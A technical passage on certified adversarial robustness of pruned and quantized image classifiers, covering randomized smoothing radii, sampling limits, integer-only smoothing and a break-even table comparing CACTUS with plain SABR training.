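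R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative probability. Suppose σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1. Then R is 0.32. If pruning changes the probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2, R drops to 0.21. The smoothed classifier gives the same answer as before, but it has lost a third of its radius.

*Accelerating Certified Robustness Training via Knowledge Transfer* (2022) describes this radius as a tight lower bound on the true radius. No method that uses only the class probabilities can certify a larger radius, but one that also examines the weights might.

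The randomized smoothing proof depends on the network only through the probabilities of its answers on noisy inputs, so the same procedure certifies a pruned or quantized network. We run the compressed network on many noisy copies of the input and count its answers. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) calls the share of images classified correctly with a certified radius of at least r the approximate certified accuracy, because the probabilities are estimated by sampling.

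Sampling also limits the certified radius. If all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same answer, we can be 99.9% confident only that p_A is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of 0.62 at σ = 0.25. With 100,000 copies, the limit is 0.95. A comparison before and after compression must therefore use the same number of copies. The device must also run the network many times for each prediction, which works against the purpose of compression.

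These radii are ℓ₂ distances (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes), so they are not comparable with ε. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and changing each of them by ε gives an ℓ₂ distance of about 55ε. A radius of 0.32 therefore guarantees robustness only for ε up to about 1.5 brightness steps.

Smoothing makes the average certified radius easy to compute, but the main compression results don't show how compression affects it. The 63.6% that Sehwag and colleagues report for a half-pruned network is a certified accuracy, not a radius. The distillation study by Vaishnavi and colleagues can't be used to isolate the effect of pruning or rounding.

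*Integer-arithmetic-only Certified Robustness for Quantized Neural Networks* (Lin, Lou and colleagues, 2021) replaces the Gaussian noise used in randomized smoothing with a discrete version that takes only values on the integer grid, so the whole method can run on a device without floating-point arithmetic. Rounding ordinary Gaussian noise would introduce an error that is hard to include in the robustness proof. The paper reports accuracy comparable to floating-point smoothing on CIFAR-10 and Caltech-101, a set of object photographs, with inference four to five times faster.

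The proof assumes the noise has the same distribution in every direction. This is true of Gaussian noise but not of noise on a grid, where points are spaced differently along a diagonal than along an axis. With σ = 0.25, or about 64 brightness steps, the difference should be negligible, but the guarantee is not quite exact.

### When the extra training pays

An engineer who already has a SABR network can work out how much certified accuracy it must lose under compression before CACTUS is worthwhile. Let u be the certified accuracy that the full network gives up for the preparation, m the further amount that the prepared network loses when compressed, and p the share of predictions that the device makes with the compressed network. On average, the prepared network loses u + p·m points. A plain network that loses L points under compression loses p·L on average. The preparation pays if

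L > m + u/p

The table applies this to Xu and Singh's figures, with all entries in points of certified accuracy. The fifth column covers only pruning, because a device that runs in int8 normally does so all the time.

| | u | m | Break-even L, always compressed | Break-even L, compressed a fifth of the time | SABR's reported loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255, 70% unstructured | 0.37 | 2.30 | 2.67 | 4.15 | 3.40 |
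| 8/255, 70% structured | 0.37 | 4.35 | 4.72 | 6.20 | 12.75 |
| 8/255, int8 | 2.48 | 3.84 | 6.32 | – | 34.01 |
| 2/255, 70% unstructured | 0.93 | −2.84 | −1.91 | 1.81 | 5.56 |
| 2/255, 70% structured | 0.93 | 0.27 | 1.20 | 4.92 | 7.91 |
| 2/255, int8 | 2.10 | 2.40 | 4.50 | – | 44.97 |

Suppose a phone runs the full network four fifths of the time and a version pruned to 70% when memory is short. At 8/255, the plain network loses 12.75 points under structured pruning, well above the break-even of 6.20, so CACTUS is the better choice. Under unstructured pruning it loses 3.40 points, below the break-even of 4.15, so plain training is better. If the phone always ran this pruned version, CACTUS would lead by 0.73 points, which is within the noise between seeds. A sensible rule is to use CACTUS only when it leads by at least about two points, because it takes longer to train.

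The int8 rows depend on the doubtful conversion discussed earlier. The int8 results on TinyImageNet suggest that the plain network would lose two or three points under a correct conversion, well below the break-even of 6.32 at 8/255. But a correct conversion should also reduce m, and if m fell to zero, the break-even would be u, or 2.48. The true break-even is therefore probably between 2.5 and 6.3 points, and an engineer whose plain network loses less than 2.5 points has no reason to train with AWP at η = 0.25.

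For a single pruned size that never changes, CACTUS should also be compared with pruning the SABR network and retraining it. A full retraining run adds at most 296 minutes, compared with 120 for CACTUS, but it leaves the original network intact, so u is zero. With two sizes, CACTUS saves up to 7.9 hours of training and stores one set of weights instead of two. The from-scratch method of Kaur and colleagues also has no full network to preserve, but it needs a complete training run for every size.
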